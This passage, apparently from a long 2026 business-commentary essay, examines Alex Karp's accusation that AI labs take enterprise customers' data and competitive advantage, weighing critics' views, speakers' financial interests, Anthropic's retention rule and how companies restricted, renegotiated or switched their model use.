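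The duopoly is also less secure than Sacks suggests. In the week before Higgins's column, Meta announced a new model with a paid tier, and Mark Zuckerberg called some other labs' pricing "very extreme". Customers can instead use open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed ones.

The trade publication SiliconANGLE, in *Alex Karp, frontier models and the real fight for Enterprise AI* (2026), calls the labs' approach "data communism", in which every company gets access to the same intelligence. It prefers "data capitalism", in which each company keeps its proprietary advantage to itself.

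The label covers both a lab that trains on the insurer's corrections without permission and a lab whose model gets good enough to match the insurer's best adjuster. The insurer would have a grievance only if the lab had broken its contract, because a business can lose its advantage to new technology without anyone stealing it.

In November, Tom Chavez argued that the labs have already trained on most of the public internet, where there is "no more juice in that squeeze", so they now need companies' know-how to stay dominant. That is a plausible motive for taking it, but a motive is only a reason to check what a lab does. Most of what his headline calls "stealing how you think" is the labs' published research on how businesses use their products.

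So Sacks, Palihapitiya and Chavez could all be right even if no lab has ever trained on a business customer's prompts without permission.

### Karp's critics

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, wrote on 7 July that Karp had a point "only if you squint". Kahn found no evidence that the labs were literally stealing customers' IP, "at least not in the way Karp seemed to suggest", and called the claim nonsense for most large businesses outside technology. He made an exception for design partners, and considered Figma the one case where a lab may have used a partner's access to build a competing product.

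Kahn argues partly from the labs' policies against training on enterprise data, but those policies are only promises. He also points out that most large enterprises reach the models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google. That protected them less than he implied, because Anthropic's June rule, which his column doesn't discuss, already required prompts sent to its strongest models through those clouds to be kept. But he is right that nobody had produced an example of a lab training on a business customer's data without permission, and Karp, who claims to hear from every enterprise he deals with, was well placed to produce one.

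Kahn partly agrees with Karp about value. He writes that many large companies worry they aren't getting enough back from AI, so he finds it odd that Karp described them as "chillaxing". When companies get nothing from AI, Kahn often blames them for failing to choose the most important uses or to reorganise their work around the model. That is partly fair, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. If an insurer has to spend a year redesigning its claims department before a model saves any money, the redesign is part of what the model costs.

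Fraser, a little-known blogger, called the whole story a myth in *AI is not stealing your data* and summed up his view as "Configuration, not conspiracy". That describes the training rules well, but it doesn't fit the June rule, which had no opt-out setting, or what a lab's staff learn in meetings with a design partner.

Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, took a position between Kahn's and Karp's. According to SmarterX, he thinks the concern is real but applies mostly to chief information officers and regulated industries, not to teams using AI for standard marketing and sales work. This is a sensible way to decide who should worry about retention, because a bank has legal duties about where it stores its records, while most marketing copy will be public anyway.

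It is a poorer guide to who could lose alpha, because regulators protect policyholders' privacy and care little about an insurer's competitive edge. For example, the insurer's marketing team might ask a model to plan a campaign and paste in a table of the company's most profitable districts. The compliance department might approve this without close review because the table contains no personal data, even though a rival would pay more for it than for a thousand policyholders' addresses.

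### The angry executives

In his column, Higgins quotes three business leaders who criticise the labs: Karp, Satya Nadella and Zuckerberg. All three sell something that a dissatisfied customer of the labs could buy instead. The column's headline suggests that many chief executives are angry, but Higgins quotes nobody from a company that buys AI and doesn't sell it.

The column mentions one ordinary customer, Starbucks. Shares in Microsoft and IBM initially fell on a media report that Starbucks was using AI to replace software it bought from them. If the report was right, Starbucks was getting some value from its tokens, and established software companies had a reason to be upset that had nothing to do with anybody's data.

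Higgins also notes that many of these companies depend on each other. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, yet in June the Trump administration held up exports of Anthropic's new models after Amazon's chief executive quietly raised concerns about them. A large company can make serious complaints about a lab in private, as Karp says his customers do, but those complaints aren't necessarily about stolen alpha.

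### What the speakers stood to gain

Tom's Hardware reported that Palantir's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day of Karp's interview, while those of other AI companies dipped. Some of Karp's supporters also have an interest in the dispute, including Palihapitiya, who invested early in Palantir, and Chavez, who has a privacy software company. Roetzer has a mild interest in customers being careful about AI but not scared away from it, because his company, SmarterX, teaches businesses to use it.

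The labs have more at stake than any of them. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to CNBC reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It would lose a great deal if those businesses came to believe Karp, so it has reason both to avoid training on their data and to deny that it does.

Kahn largely didn't side with Karp, even though his own industry has a grievance against the labs over copyrighted journalism. That makes his verdict a little more persuasive.

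Kahn also says a friend in finance suggested that Karp and Nadella were really worried about the labs' plans to sell shares to the public. A fund with $10 billion, all of it invested, would have to sell $200 million of something else to put 2 per cent into Anthropic. A manager who wanted to keep the same amount in technology might sell Palantir. If enough funds did this, Palantir's share price would fall even if its business was doing well.

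Anthropic's offering on 19 November sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). But the theory is still one unnamed person's guess about Karp's motives. Investors' fear that businesses would drop Palantir for the labs' own products explains his irritation just as well.

Even if the guess is right, it explains only why Karp spoke. He had reason to make this accusation whether or not it was true, so an insurer learns little from hearing it. A bare denial from the labs is also weak evidence, because they would have reason to deny the accusation either way. Better evidence would be facts that don't depend on the speaker, such as the wording of the training clause or the dates when Krieger left Figma's board and Anthropic launched Claude Design.

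When Chavez warned media executives about Google in 2004, they took him for another entrepreneur promoting his own product. He was, but that was a good reason to check his argument, and they dismissed it without checking. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising market the executives depended on.

### Companies that restricted the models

In September some companies acted on the fear that Karp had described. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms doing sensitive work had begun to demand new guarantees from the labs, or to reduce or stop some of their use of the labs' models. It described rising "paranoia" over whether Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from customers' intellectual property.

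A Tom's Hardware summary of that report, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, adds that some companies limited which models employees could use and for which tasks. The companies feared that the labs might train on their information, which is different from discovering that a lab had done so. The summary traces this fear to Anthropic's June retention rule.

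Palantir's place on the list adds almost nothing to Karp's case, since he runs the company. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that does much of its work for the American government, handles material it would have to protect from any supplier. Nvidia, the most interesting of the three, sells the sovereign system with Palantir, so it gains if customers want their own machines. But the labs are also among the biggest users of its chips, and it has little to gain by insulting them. Its caution therefore suggests that a well-informed company thought the risk serious enough to justify some inconvenience.

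Both labs repeated that by default they don't train on data from customers with enterprise contracts. OpenAI said it uses metadata, the records of how customers use the service, only "to better understand how our services are used". Anthropic said that its metadata is aggregated and anonymised, and the labs don't train models on the metadata.

These comments are more relevant than the labs' August and September statements to whether a supplier will become a competitor, and they are not very reassuring. A lab that wants to sell to all insurers could still use anonymised records, because it doesn't need to know which insurer sent the traffic.

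### Companies that negotiated and stayed

Many other companies asked for better terms so they could use the models more. Anthropic says it discussed its new safeguards with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and with every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. According to PYMNTS, Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative.

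Wells Fargo said it got what it had asked for, with logs kept in its own environment under its own keys. Another customer said the safeguards let it apply AI in parts of the business where it couldn't before. The comments show that some large companies had kept sensitive work away from Claude and wanted a way to use Claude for it. Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so readers can't tell from them how many customers were satisfied.

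Two of the companies that Anthropic quotes have particular reason to be wary. Rogo sells AI to bankers and competes with Claude's finance features, and Cognition makes coding agents, as Anthropic does. Both praised the new safeguards for keeping their customers' data private. But customer-held storage wouldn't protect them from competition, and their praise doesn't mean that either company has stopped worrying about it. A start-up may dislike its supplier's plans and still need the supplier's best model.

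Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, moved closer to Anthropic that summer and promoted a joint effort called Claudeforce. Just before an earnings call, it showed a video in which its chief executive, Marc Benioff, discussed the product with Amodei, according to Cloud Wars. Salesforce holds other companies' sales records, so it would be in serious trouble if it gave them to a supplier that misused them. Amodei told CNBC in late August that the planned safeguards were meant to help keep Salesforce customers' data private.

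The negotiations are also relevant to Sacks's claim that businesses have too little leverage. Anthropic exempted eligible customers from its retention rule after only twelve weeks, so large banks evidently have plenty of leverage when they object together. The regional insurer can benefit from their objections without doing anything, if Anthropic counts it as eligible.

### Companies that wanted a lower bill

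Some customers turned to other models mainly because of price. In early July Axios reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, and that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek. Cursor had built its latest model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios also cited growing use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

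This fits Karp's complaint about expensive tokens better than his complaint about lost alpha. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines keeps its prompts in-house, but one that uses the Chinese developer's own service sends them to another lab. A company worried mainly about its secrets would be unlikely to do that. OpenRouter traffic is also weak evidence about large enterprises, since most of them buy through a cloud provider or a direct contract.

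Axios found one developer who was using Anthropic's tools less, partly because of Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI, a reason unrelated to price or data.

### Whether every enterprise is livid

Karp said that people at "every single enterprise" he deals with were livid. Taken literally, this is a claim about Palantir's customers, and only Karp knows what they told him. Headlines extended the claim to American business in general. That broader claim is false, because Salesforce was building products with Anthropic and other large companies were negotiating for ways to give Claude more of their work.

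Anthropic was also winning business customers just before Karp spoke. According to a Wallstreetcn headline of 17 June, 41 per cent of businesses subscribed to Anthropic, a larger share than OpenAI's. The figure predates the interview by two weeks, so it can't show how customers reacted to him, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies across the country believe they are paying to have their data and know-how taken. Axios quotes Karp himself calling Amodei a "historic figure" and saying that he had never seen anything like Anthropic's success.

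But customers can be angry and keep buying. The insurer might resent its token bill and distrust the lab, yet renew because a rival insurer with a better model would settle claims faster. Sales at Anthropic and Palantir could therefore rise despite a good deal of private anger. Companies can also buy from both, as many of Palantir's customers do when they run Claude on its platform.

Customers' actions are more informative than their feelings. The objections to Anthropic's June rule were mostly about compliance, but the firms in The Information's report cut back some of their use because they feared for their intellectual property. Karp described that fear accurately but attributed it to far more companies than have shown it.
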